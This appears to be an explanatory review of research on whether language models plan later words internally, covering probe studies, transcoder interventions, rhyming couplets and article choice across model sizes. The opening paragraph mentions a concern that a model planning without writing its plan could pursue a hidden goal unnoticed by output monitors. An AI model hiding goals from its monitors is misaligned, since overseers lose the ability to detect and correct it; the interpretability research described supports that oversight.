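# Does internal planning in language models grow with model size, and what does rising probe accuracy show?

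## What planning, probes and model size mean here

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, and its developers first train it to predict only the next piece. The internal planning hypothesis is that such a model nevertheless internally represents a word or idea that it will write later, and that this representation affects the text it writes before then. Researchers have mostly looked for planning with probes, small classifiers that try to predict the later text from the model's internal state. In several studies, probes are more accurate on larger models, but researchers disagree about what that means. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give a practical reason to study planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, they warn that a model able to plan without writing the plan down could pursue a hidden goal without alerting anyone who monitors its output.

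### How a model writes

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and line breaks from a fixed vocabulary. The Qwen3 models, open models from Alibaba used in many of the planning experiments, have a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

The model turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to each vector, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Later tokens never affect the vectors of earlier ones. A hidden state is the vector at one token position after one layer, and the number of entries in it is the model's width.

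To choose the next token, the model converts the last hidden state at the last position into a score z for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of token i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. The model then either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling), appends it to the text and runs again.

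Greedy decoding suits probing because each prompt always leads to the same response, so every stored hidden state has one correct label. But this also means that a powerful enough predictor can always work out the response from the prompt, if only by running a copy of the model. Successful prediction therefore shows little about planning unless the predictor is weak, which is one reason researchers keep their probes small.

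### Making a planning probe

*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure in full. In its story task, the researchers give a model a prompt that asks for a story with an animal character. Before the model starts writing, they store the hidden state at the end of the prompt for each layer. The model then writes the story by greedy decoding, and they label the prompt with the animal in the story. Repeating this for many prompts gives them pairs of hidden states and animals. They use 60% of the pairs to train a classifier (the probe) to predict the animal from the hidden state, 20% to choose the best layer and probe size, and the remaining 20% to compute the final score.

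Dong and colleagues use the same procedure to predict other properties: the length of the response, the number of steps in a mathematical solution, the multiple-choice answer a model gives after an explanation, and whether an answer will be correct. They require that the first token of the response not reveal the property. Except for correctness, the labels describe what the model wrote, regardless of what a good response would have contained. Two models given the same prompts will write different responses, so their probes are tested on different labels.

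The simplest probe is linear. For a hidden state h it computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where W is a grid of weights with one row for each possible label and one column for each number in h, and b holds one offset per label. The product Wh + b gives every label a score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities as before. Training adjusts W and b to raise the probability of the correct label across the training pairs. A probe with one hidden layer, or MLP, first computes a set of intermediate units from h and then applies the same formula to those, which lets it detect combinations that a linear probe misses. When the property is a quantity, such as length, the probe outputs a single number instead.

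Much of the work on planning uses rhyming couplets, because the first line limits which words can end the second before the second begins. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, give models a first line such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and train linear probes to predict the word that will end the second line, such as "night". The first lines come from 1,200 couplets written by a language model, and each model under study writes its own second lines. A probe at the last-word position, which holds the first line's rhyme word, can succeed by recognising "fright". The newline position, the token that ends the first line, might hold a plan for the second.

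Accuracy is the share of unseen examples that a probe labels correctly, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right label is among the probe's five best guesses. For each label, F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the probe's guesses of that label that are right and the share of true cases that it finds. Rank correlations (Spearman's and Kendall's) run from −1 to 1 and measure how well the probe puts examples in order, for instance from the shortest response to the longest, even if its predicted values are off. All of these scores need a baseline, since guessing among four equally common animals, for example, already gives an accuracy of 25%.

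A probe that beats its baseline on unseen examples shows that the property is decodable from the hidden state.

### Future Lens

An early result of this kind came from *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether a single hidden state contains information about tokens beyond the next one. The study used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. One of its methods was a linear model fitted to the hidden states of 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. Another moved a single hidden state from its original text into a short artificial prompt, optimised so that GPT-J would generate the text that followed in the original.

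The optimised prompt worked best, recovering the later tokens with more than 48% accuracy at some layers, against 20.1% for a baseline that used only counts of token pairs. The two versions of the linear model that Pal and colleagues tried recovered much less. At layer 14, where the optimised prompt did best, it scored 52% on contexts whose last token was a lowercase word after a space, while the linear models scored 26% and 21%. Accuracy therefore differed considerably with the method used to read the same hidden states.

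Accuracy for the later tokens peaked in the middle layers, while accuracy for the next token peaked at the last layer. Accuracy for the later tokens also depended on GPT-J's confidence in its next token. For the token after that, accuracy was 26% when confidence was below 30% and 95% when it was above 90%. Many of the later tokens that were predicted correctly may therefore come from text that is easy to continue. Pal and colleagues also drew their examples only from places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which leaves out harder text. They tested only one model, so their result doesn't show whether accuracy changes with model size. They looked no more than four tokens ahead and did not call what they found planning.

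### When a prediction is a plan

Dong and colleagues conclude that a model plans its response if a probe can predict a property of that response better than chance. Hanna and Ameisen object that when a model prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, yet the model needs no plan because each number follows from the one before.

They therefore define latent planning by what a representation causes. The model must have an internal representation of a later word or concept, and that representation must have two effects. It must cause the model to write that word or concept at least two tokens later (forward planning), and it must cause the model to write the words in between so that the later word fits (backward planning).

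Given the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", a model meets both conditions if it represents "accountant" at the end of the prompt and that representation causes it to write "an" instead of "a", and then "accountant". In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may well represent "Austin" at the token "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. If so, the model has planned forward. But the word "is" can be guessed without knowing the capital of Texas, so the representation of "Austin" may not be what causes the model to write "is". Unless it is the cause, the model has not planned backward.

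Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, use the same two terms but define forward planning slightly more loosely. They count it as present whenever an earlier hidden state encodes a property of a later word, and require a causal effect only for the planning to be successful. Hanna and Ameisen's stricter definition is more useful here, because accepting encoding alone as planning would settle the dispute over probes by definition.

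The alternative to planning is improvisation, which *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes as choosing a word only when the model must write it. A model can rhyme well this way by writing most of the second line without regard to the rhyme, then choosing a final word that rhymes with the last word of the first line. Good couplets are therefore weak evidence of planning.

### Testing what a representation causes

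Researchers find out what a hidden state causes by changing it and observing the output. Ablation removes a component, usually by setting it to zero. Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run with one the model produced in another run. Jacopin, for instance, takes the replacement from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. Steering adds a vector to the hidden state. Maar and colleagues compute the average hidden state for lines with one rhyme, subtract the average for lines with another, multiply the difference by 1.5 and add it at a single token. In one example, Gemma2 9B continued a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", which differs from the original well before the rhyme. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that imitates one of the model's feed-forward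 networks through a much wider layer in which most units are zero on any given input. Each unit, called a transcoder feature, ideally responds to a single concept, so researchers can ablate or strengthen the feature for "accountant" without intervening on the others.

### What changes with size

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so Qwen3-14B has roughly 14 billion. More parameters can mean more layers, wider hidden states or both. The standard Qwen3 models have 28 layers at 0.6B and 1.7B, 36 at 4B and 8B, and 64 at 32B. Width grows more steadily. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Ormerod, 2026) lists 2,048 numbers per hidden state for the 1.7B model, 2,560 for 4B, 4,096 for 8B and 5,120 for 14B. W has a column for each of those numbers, so a linear probe on the 14B model has 2.5 times as many weights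 as one that predicts the same labels on the 1.7B model.

A model family is a set of models of different sizes that a developer releases together, with similar architecture and training. Sizes are best compared within a family, because models from different families also differ in their data, design and tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). For example, Ma and Rui found that the rhyme word at the end of a line is one token before the newline in Qwen3 and Llama-3 but two tokens before it in Gemma-3, which handles the comma at the end of the line differently. Dong and colleagues report that their probes do better on larger models within each of four families, but that the pattern does not carry over from one family to another.

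Models in the same family can also differ in more than size. The Qwen Team used one pre-training dataset of about 36 trillion tokens for all the Qwen3 models, but later trained the smaller ones partly by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. A difference between a small and a large Qwen3 model could therefore come from distillation rather than size. Biderman and colleagues (2023) built the Pythia family for comparing models of different sizes, with the same architecture and the same order of training data at every size. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) uses Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with ten training runs from different random seeds for each of the five smallest sizes. With repeated runs, researchers can check whether models of different sizes differ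 more than models of the same size do.

### Four readings of a rising curve

If probes predict later text more accurately in larger models of the same family, the most direct interpretation is that larger models plan more. In that case, intervening on a model's representation of a later word should change both that word and the words before it, and should do so more reliably in larger models.

Larger models may also represent more about the coming text without using it. Ma and Rui distinguish information that a probe can find at a position from information that the model uses when it writes. If only the first kind grows with model size, probe accuracy will rise while interventions at the same position still have little effect.

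Planning may instead depend more on the task than on model size. A model might plan ahead when choosing between "a" and "an", a choice that comes up constantly in its training text, but write couplets without planning. How steeply planning rises with model size would then depend largely on which task researchers picked.

Finally, probe accuracy may rise with model size because the measurement favours large models. Their wider hidden states give a probe more dimensions to use, and the labels come from the models' own writing, which may be easier to predict when the model is larger. If so, the rise should shrink or disappear when researchers use equally powerful probes and equally hard labels for every model size.

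## Probe evidence that larger models plan more

Dong and colleagues make the most direct case from probes that larger models plan more. They trained probes to predict six properties of a response, then repeated the experiments for two of those properties on ten models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The larger models gave higher probe scores in every model family tested, and Dong and colleagues conclude that planning ability grows with size.

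### Six properties of a response

The six properties fall into three groups. Length and the number of reasoning steps describe a response's structure, the story animal and the multiple-choice answer describe its content, and the last two properties describe behaviour, meaning whether the model gets something right. Each property has two datasets, so that a probe trained on one can be tested on the other.

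| Property | What the probe predicts | Datasets | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | Number of tokens | UltraChat, AlpacaEval | Correlation of 0 |
| Reasoning steps | Number of steps in a maths solution | GSM8K, MATH | Correlation of 0 |
| Story animal | One of four animals | TinyStories, ROCStories | 25% |
| Multiple-choice answer | One of five options | CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA | 20% |
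| Answer correctness | Right or wrong | MedMCQA, ARC-Challenge | 50% |
| Factual stance | Whether the model's verdict on a statement matches the truth | CREAK, FEVER | 50% |

Dong and colleagues define planning as the encoding of a long-term property that can't be inferred from the next token alone. To show why, they describe a model that answers yes-or-no questions in either French or English. A probe could narrow the answer to "oui" or "non" just by detecting that the next token will be French, which involves no looking ahead. They therefore word their prompts so that the first token doesn't reveal the property. In the multiple-choice task, the model must give a one-sentence explanation before it picks an option. In the story task, it receives the first sentence of a story and adds one sentence that introduces an animal. Given an opening about a big car named Dependable, one model wrote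 that as Dependable was cruising down the highway, a chatty parrot turned up. The probe has to predict "parrot" before the model writes the sentence's first word, "As". The story task tests a fairly short look-ahead of about ten words in this example, while a response in the length task can run to 1,000 tokens.

The researchers then dropped stories with several animals or with an animal in the first two words, solutions with more than eight steps, and responses shorter than eight tokens. For each model, they kept only the four animals that appeared most often in its stories. They also balanced the classes and made every model's dataset the same size.

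Some of the hidden states come from partway through a response rather than before the model starts writing. To get more examples, Dong and colleagues cut some responses off several tokens before the animal, the chosen option or the end of the text, ran the model on the prompt plus the partial response, and stored the hidden state at the cut. They kept each partial response in the same split as the original, so the test set appears to contain partial responses too. Predicting "parrot" a few tokens before the word is easier than predicting it from the prompt, so the main scores may overstate how much a probe can predict from the prompt alone.

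Each probe has one hidden layer. The researchers tested eleven widths for that layer, doubling from 1 to 1,024 units, and tried each width on every layer of the language model. For a 32-layer model, that makes 352 combinations. They set aside 20% of the data to choose the best combination, and averaged the final scores over three random seeds.

### Results at 7 to 8 billion parameters

The main experiments use four pairs of models of similar size. Each pair has a base model, trained only to predict the next token, and a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the true values for the two structural properties. The "new dataset" columns show results for probes trained on UltraChat and tested on AlpacaEval, or trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH.

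| Model | Length, same dataset | Length, new dataset | Steps, same dataset | Steps, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Mistral-7B (base) | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2-7B (base) | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
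| Llama-2-7B (base) | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Every correlation is well above zero, including those on new datasets. For the other four properties, the probes beat guessing in both base and fine-tuned models, on both familiar and new datasets. Dong and colleagues take this transfer as a sign that the probes detect something general about the task. But in the fine-tuned models, the correlation for length drops by 0.21 to 0.33 on new datasets, so a good part of the original score came from regularities that do not carry over. Rank correlations also hide errors in the predicted values. On MATH, the step predictions for Llama-2-7B-Chat have a rank correlation of 0.47 with the truth, but a Pearson correlation (which measures how closely predicted and true values follow a straight line) of only 0.12.

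Dong and colleagues report that fine-tuned models do better than base models on both structural properties, and suggest that models need fine-tuning to plan structure well. Their figures strongly support this for length but not for reasoning steps. Qwen2's base model scores slightly higher than its fine-tuned version on GSM8K, and on MATH all four base models equal or beat their fine-tuned versions. The advantage on length may also come from the prompts rather than from planning, because base models received worked examples while fine-tuned models received a plain request.

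In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) also found that length is decodable, using a simpler probe. Their linear probes had minimal capacity, and the results showed that the hidden states linearly encode how much of the response remains. They also point out that step-by-step solutions have predictable lengths and that answers that retrieve a fact stop after a few sentences. A probe that detected only the kind of request would therefore already predict length fairly well.

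Dong and colleagues also found that small probes were enough. Averaged over layers, scores stopped improving at a width of about 8 units for the two behavioural properties, 16 for the structural ones and 32 for the content ones. Going beyond 128 units didn't help and sometimes led to overfitting, where a probe learns accidental patterns in its training data. This counts against the worry that the probe does all the computation itself, say by solving the maths problem. But it doesn't rule that out, because even a 16-unit probe has more than 65,000 weights when the hidden state contains 4,096 numbers.

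Scores for the structural properties peaked in the middle layers, and those for the content properties peaked in later layers. Answer correctness and factual stance were about equally decodable in every layer after the first few. These two properties fit the idea of a plan least well. A model that gets a medical question wrong presumably did not plan to, and a probe can predict the mistake if the hidden state merely reflects how hard or unfamiliar the question is. If the probe is detecting features of the question, we would expect it to succeed in early layers and with just 8 units, as it did.

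### The comparison between sizes

For the size comparison, Dong and colleagues used fine-tuned models from four families:

- Llama-2-chat at 7B, 13B and 70B
- Llama-3-Instruct at 8B and 70B
- Qwen-2-Instruct at 7B and 72B
- Qwen-2.5-Instruct at 1.5B, 32B and 72B

They repeated the search over layers and probe widths for each model, probing for response length on UltraChat and the story animal on TinyStories. They report that larger models scored higher on both within each family. A larger model did not always score higher than a smaller one from another family, and they suggest that differences in architecture also play a part.

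The consistency within families is the best evidence here for a real effect of size. If size made no difference, three models would fall in ascending order by chance one time in six, and two models one time in two. All four families would then show a rise on a given task about one time in 144 (6 × 2 × 2 × 6). The two tasks also have little in common, since the target in one is a quantity that depends on the whole response and in the other is a single word.

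The size of the effect is harder to state, because the paper's plots do not give the unit of model size for the slopes of their trend lines. There is one line per task, with a slope of 0.019 in F1 for animals and 0.042 in Spearman's correlation for length. The scale is most likely logarithmic, since a slope of 0.019 per billion parameters would raise F1 by 1.3 between the smallest and the largest model, and F1 never exceeds 1. Depending on the base of the logarithm, going from 1.5B to 72B would then add between 0.03 and 0.11 to F1 and between 0.07 and 0.23 to the correlation for length. These would be modest gains for a model 48 times as large. The trend lines also appear to pool all ten models, which mixes the rise within model families with the differences between them.

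Fine-tuning made a bigger difference than size did in most of the pairs above. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, probe scores for response length were between 0.19 (Mistral) and 0.43 (Llama-3) higher in the fine-tuned models than in their base versions. The size comparison contains only fine-tuned models, so if a developer's fine-tuning makes response length more regular in its large models than in its small ones, probe scores will rise with size even if size itself has no effect.

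Dong and colleagues left out base models because the smaller ones accept only short inputs, which limits how many worked examples fit in the prompt, and the larger ones did not follow instructions when given the same prompts. They left out answer correctness and factual stance because large models gave too few wrong answers to balance the classes. They give no reason for omitting reasoning steps and the multiple-choice answer. The claim about size therefore rests on two of the six properties, with one dataset for each.

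Two of the four families have only two sizes, which can show a rise but not whether it is steady, levels off or happens suddenly at some size. Qwen-2.5 has three sizes, but most of any change could occur in the gap between 1.5B and 32B. The results may also not be comparable across sizes, because larger models usually have more layers for the search to choose from and each model has its own four animals to tell apart.

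### What happens during the response

Dong and colleagues tested whether the story animal and answer correctness stay decodable throughout a response by applying their trained probes at evenly spaced points. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and recovered towards the end. If a model settles on an animal before it starts writing, one might expect the animal to stay decodable until the model writes it. They interpret the pattern as three phases: the model first forms an overview of the response, then attends to local wording, and finally has enough context for the outcome to become clear.

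The dip has at least two other explanations. First, if the probes were trained on the enlarged dataset described above, their training data came from the end of the prompt and from points shortly before the key word. Such probes would do well near those two places and worse in between, whatever the model was doing. Second, the plan may remain in the hidden states of the prompt. Later tokens can access those states through attention, so the model can use the plan without copying it to every position. A low score in the middle of the sentence would then show only that the plan is not stored at that position. One could distinguish these explanations by training a new probe at each position.

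Dong and colleagues also prompted each model, in separate runs, to estimate the length of its answer in tokens or to name the animal it would use, and compared the reply with what the model had written. Base models did no better than chance and sometimes worse. Fine-tuned models did slightly better, but still much worse than the probes. The researchers conclude that models encode more about their upcoming responses than they can state.

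This comparison favours the probes, because they learn from many labelled examples, while a fine-tuned model gets only the question and a base model gets a few examples. Little in a language model's training teaches it how many tokens a text contains, either. That could explain estimates that are consistently too high or too low, but such errors don't affect a rank correlation, which depends only on whether the model gives larger numbers for longer answers. The models mostly failed to do that too. So the information a probe extracts is not readily available to the model when it answers a question about itself. This result is equally compatible with a plan that the model cannot report and with information that the model does not use.

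### From prediction to planning

The argument from a successful probe to a plan has several steps, which are easier to assess when set out separately:

1. On unseen examples, a probe predicts a property of the response from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, and does so better than guessing.
2. The hidden state therefore contains information about that property.
3. The first token of the response does not reveal the property, so the information concerns text further ahead.
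4. The information is about the response itself, and is more than a feature of the prompt (its topic, say, or its difficulty) that tends to go with the property.
5. The representation influences the output, so that changing it would change what the model writes. **(Left open by the authors.)**
6. The model therefore plans that property of its response.

The experiments support the first three premises well, apart from the uncertainty about partial responses. Those three premises are enough to establish planning as Dong and colleagues define it.

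The evidence for premise 4 is weaker. Testing on a second dataset rules out explanations specific to the first, but many features of a prompt matter in both. For example, harder maths problems need more steps in both GSM8K and MATH. In another TinyStories example, the opening sentence has a girl named Mia going for a walk, and the model continues with her strolling through the park and noticing a group of birds. A probe could predict "bird" more often than chance from a hidden state that represented only an outdoor scene, even if the model didn't represent any particular animal until it reached the word. A predictor given the text of the prompt but not the model's hidden states would be a better baseline than guessing. If the probe beat that predictor by a wide margin, premise 4 would be much more convincing.

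Sampling several responses to each prompt would be another check. Greedy decoding gives each prompt exactly one animal, which may make the response look more settled than it is. If the model wrote ten continuations of Mia's walk with some randomness and a different animal appeared in most of them, the hidden state at the end of the prompt would hardly represent a decision. Dong and colleagues propose averaging labels over about ten samples, or training probes to predict the whole distribution, but leave both to future work.

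Premise 5 distinguishes a plan from a forecast. Dong and colleagues say that causal experiments remain to be done, and their review of earlier research notes that hidden states encode more information than models actively use. Hanna and Ameisen's definition of latent planning requires this premise and also an effect on the words in between. In the multiple-choice task, one model was asked where Sammy would go to find people. It wrote that he wanted to be around people and so would go to a populated area, and then chose "populated areas". The model may have settled on the option first and written an explanation to suit it, or it may have written the explanation from the question and then picked the option that matched. A probe could predict the answer from the prompt in either case, so its accuracy alone doesn't establish premise 5.

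The claim about size also needs the premise that a higher probe score means more planning. Even if premise 5 held for every model compared, a larger model might store the same plan in a form that is easier for a small probe to decode. Premise 5 may also hold for only some models. Ma and Rui found that their rhyme probes also improve with size in three model families, but that only one of their models, Gemma-3-27B, relied on what the probes detected at the newline position.

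Some of the uses that Dong and colleagues suggest for their probes require only accurate predictions. An operator could reserve computing power for responses that a probe predicts will be long, or flag an answer that it predicts will be wrong. But their proposal to steer a response by changing its plan in advance would work only if premise 5 is true.

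## Intervention evidence that larger models plan more

Unlike probes, interventions can test whether a model uses the information in its hidden states. Two studies that intervened on models of many sizes report that planning increases with size, but they disagree about the size at which it begins. Maar and colleagues find planning in models with 1 billion parameters, while Hanna and Ameisen find that only models with 14 billion or more consistently succeed at simple planning tasks.

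### A planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Both studies follow up an experiment on a single model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise, with features for the rhyme and features for the meaning combining at the end of the line to favour "rabbit".

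They traced the word back using a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can each contribute to the output of several layers. Important features were active at the newline, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit", and these later promoted the final word.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" much more often, and the rest of the line changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The original line needs a comparison to bring in a rabbit, and the researchers traced the word "like" to the same "rabbit" features. The planned word therefore met both requirements for latent planning, since it caused the ending and shaped the words before it.

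In a broader test, Lindsey and colleagues injected a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases, but it did not always build the line towards that word. After a first line about the silver moon, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", where the mention of a meadow leads naturally to the colour. In a poem about a bot named Claude, it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", where nothing earlier in the line leads to "green". The 70% figure therefore measures control over the last word, and is weaker evidence of whether the model prepared for it.

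Injection also shows only that the model responds to a planned word when researchers insert one. Suppression is better evidence that the model was relying on its own plan, but the suppression results come from individual examples. However, the position of the effect supports the planning account. In the carrot couplet, the researchers repeated the intervention one token at a time, and only the intervention at the newline changed the last word.

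Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the transcoder may have missed the features, or the model may not have planned. Their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, on poems and other topics, and they chose to present successes. Their experiments show that a commercial model can plan a rhyme, but they tested planning in only one model, so they provide no evidence about whether planning grows with model size.

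### Choosing "a" or "an" before the noun

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same kind of mechanism in Qwen3 models of different sizes, starting with much shorter plans. In their main task, the model completes a description such as "Someone who handles financial records is" and must choose "a" or "an" before writing the noun.

The dataset contains 458 descriptions of professions and everyday objects, and 353 of the nouns take "a". A model could therefore score 77% by always writing "a". To avoid rewarding this, Hanna and Ameisen measured recall separately for each article. Recall of "an" is how often the model writes "an" when the noun requires it.

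In the first of two similar tasks, the model continues a text such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", and must choose "is" or "are" before it writes the number. In the second, it completes a Spanish description and must choose the article "el" or "la" to match the gender of the coming noun. All the models did well on the more common form in each task, so the differences between sizes are in the less common form.

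| Choice | Examples | Less common form | Recall of the less common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | 458 | "an" | Zero at 0.6B and 1.7B, rising through 4B and 8B, above 0.8 at 14B |
| "is" or "are" | 360 | "is" | Failure at 0.6B and 1.7B, just below chance at 4B, perfect from 8B |
| "el" or "la" | 411 | "la" | Rises with size but never exceeds 0.6 |

Recall rises with model size in every task, but models master "is" at a smaller size than "an", and none of the tested models masters "la". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the Spanish results may be poor because Qwen3 is less capable in languages other than English and Chinese.

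A small model might choose the wrong verb simply because it can't work out the answer. To check, Hanna and Ameisen supplied the verb and let the model write the number. Every model gave the right number every time when the verb was correct, and the smaller models still did so almost every time when it was wrong, producing phrases such as "there are 1 dog". The smaller models could therefore do the subtraction, but did not use the result when choosing the verb.

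The equivalent check for "a" and "an" gives a less clear result. When the researchers supplied the correct article, models larger than 4B wrote the intended noun more than 80% of the time, but smaller models did so less often. Some of the smaller models' errors may therefore come from failing to identify the noun. That can't explain why the two smallest models never wrote "an", since they produced many of the nouns when given the article.

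The 14B and 32B models reacted differently to a wrong verb. Given "is" where the answer was not 1, they tended to write "1" anyway, making the number fit the verb. Hanna and Ameisen are unsure why, but note that these models seem more sensitive to subject-verb agreement. Part of the improvement with size could therefore be a stronger preference for grammatical sentences. But that preference would not be enough by itself, because the model chooses the verb before it writes the number, and can only make the two agree if it already has some information about the number.

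Instruction tuning (fine-tuning a model to follow instructions) also affects recall, and its effect differs between tasks. The models in these experiments were instruction-tuned, but Hanna and Ameisen also tested the base versions, which had higher recall of "an" from 1.7B upwards. On "is", the instruction-tuned models did much better, and the base models never reached high recall. The researchers think this is because the article task resembles ordinary training text, whereas instruction tuning puts more emphasis on maths.

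### Suppressing and boosting the planned noun

A model could get "an" right without planning "accountant" or any other particular noun, if it had learned that descriptions involving finance often precede "an". Hanna and Ameisen therefore searched for transcoder features that represented the noun before the model wrote the article. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the last token of the prompt and either raised the score of the planned word (or its beginning) or had the planned word in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most.

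They then set a model's planning features to zero where it had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. Setting them to zero made models less likely to write "an" when it was correct, and boosting them made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect on nouns that take "a", which makes sense if "a" is the model's default and only "an" needs support from the planned noun.

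The boosting improved performance at 4B, 8B and 14B, with slightly larger gains in the larger models. As a control, the researchers made the same changes to equal numbers of randomly chosen features that were active at the same token. Zeroing random features sometimes hurt performance, but boosting them did not improve it, so the gains depend on which features are boosted.

A simpler explanation is that the "accountant" feature might push the model towards "an" directly, because its output vector happens to resemble the one for "an". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions with all other features held fixed, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. The effects became much weaker, and boosting the planning features now hurt as often as it helped. Most of the original effect must therefore pass through other features, including some that promote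 "a" or "an".

They found further support when they boosted the same planning features in short children's stories. The models often wrote the planned noun, but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. So the models seem to use these features to choose an article only where the context calls for one.

A sceptic could also say that "an accountant" is effectively one unit spread over several tokens, so writing "an" is just the start of writing the noun. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1", where the interventions also worked. I expect models have seen "is" before many things other than "1".

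The number of active planning features helps explain the differences between model sizes. On nouns that take "an", the 0.6B and 1.7B models had very few. The 4B and 8B models had many when they chose correctly and far fewer when they chose wrongly, and the 14B model had many in both cases. The mid-sized models therefore appear to have the right mechanism but often fail to activate it.

The interventions are less useful than the recall scores for comparing model sizes. The two smallest models never wrote "an", so there were no correct cases in which to zero the features. The 14B model got at most about 20 of the 105 "an" nouns wrong, so its boosting results rest on few examples. Multiplying an inactive feature by five has no effect, which limits what boosting could achieve in the smallest models.

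In Spanish, the interventions had little effect at any model size, mainly because Hanna and Ameisen found few planning features to change. Interventions had more effect in a small test of ten Chinese sentences. Chinese puts a measure word, similar to "loaf" in "one loaf of bread", between a number and a noun, and the right measure word depends on the noun. When the researchers replaced the planning features for one noun with those for another, larger models generally switched to the expected measure word more often, with rates rising from 20% to 52.2%. Direct effects accounted for about half of this, so the evidence for an intermediate step is weaker than in English.

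### Couplets in Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen next tested whether Qwen3 models plan across a whole line of verse, as Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to do. They had Qwen3-32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics, and each model wrote the second lines by greedy decoding. The share of second lines that rhymed rose with model size to about 60% at 14B, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme. For the first line "Two hearts entwined where vows take root," the 0.6B model wrote "And where the stars are born, they sing," and the 14B model wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit."

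When the researchers traced how the larger models found their rhymes, they saw little planning at the start of the second line. Near the end of the line, features that detect an approaching line ending became active. These features directed the model's attention back to the end of the first line, where it retrieved the sound to rhyme with. Boosting them early in the second line made models above 0.6B rhyme more than two tokens too soon. Suppressing them cut these models' rhyming accuracy to below 20% on couplets they had previously rhymed correctly.

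To test for planning, the researchers changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line. They multiplied the features for the original sound by −3 and those for a different sound by 7, then let the model write. The 8B and 14B models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, not far below their normal rhyming rate.

This counts as forward planning, but that condition is easy to meet in a couplet. The features represent the sound of a word the model has already read, and a model that improvises its rhyme must also look up that sound when it reaches the end of the second line. Changing the sound would therefore change the rhyme whether the model planned it or improvised it. The test of planning is whether the words in between lead up to the new rhyme.

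Steering towards a new rhyme changed the earlier words of the second line in the 8B and 14B models, where the steered line diverged from the original sooner than a randomly sampled, unsteered line did. In the 0.6B and 1.7B models, steering changed the line no more than random sampling did. Hanna and Ameisen then removed the last word from both the original second line and the steered one, and had the model complete each while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the steered words prepared for that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often after them, but it produced the rhyme about equally often after either line.

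They also had the model complete the steered lines without steering. It returned to the original rhyme in close to 60% of cases, compared with almost 100% for the original lines. The drop could mean that the original words had prepared for the original rhyme. However, the researchers had selected couplets in which the model rhymed successfully, which pushes the figure for the original lines towards 100% regardless of the words leading up to the rhyme.

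Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models lack strong backward planning in couplets, though results for the 8B and 14B models lean slightly toward it. Their test could miss weak preparation because the model still had access to the first line and its altered rhyme features. It could therefore retrieve the new sound at the last moment, even if the preceding words did nothing to prepare for it.

### Steering ordinary prose towards a word

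In a minority of the 14B model's couplets, the researchers found features more like the "rabbit" features. Each was for a specific word, such as "night", and became active shortly before the model wrote that word, often in a set phrase such as "in the night". The researchers called these local planning features because the model might use them to prepare for a short phrase even if it doesn't plan the whole line.

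Hanna and Ameisen tested whether such features could shape the preceding words by boosting them to three to seven times their normal strength while the models continued fragments of children's stories. In one story, Mia sees a cat and starts to follow it. With the "night" feature boosted, she instead "saw a cat in the night". Boosting the "dream" feature often produced "recurring dream" or "American dream".

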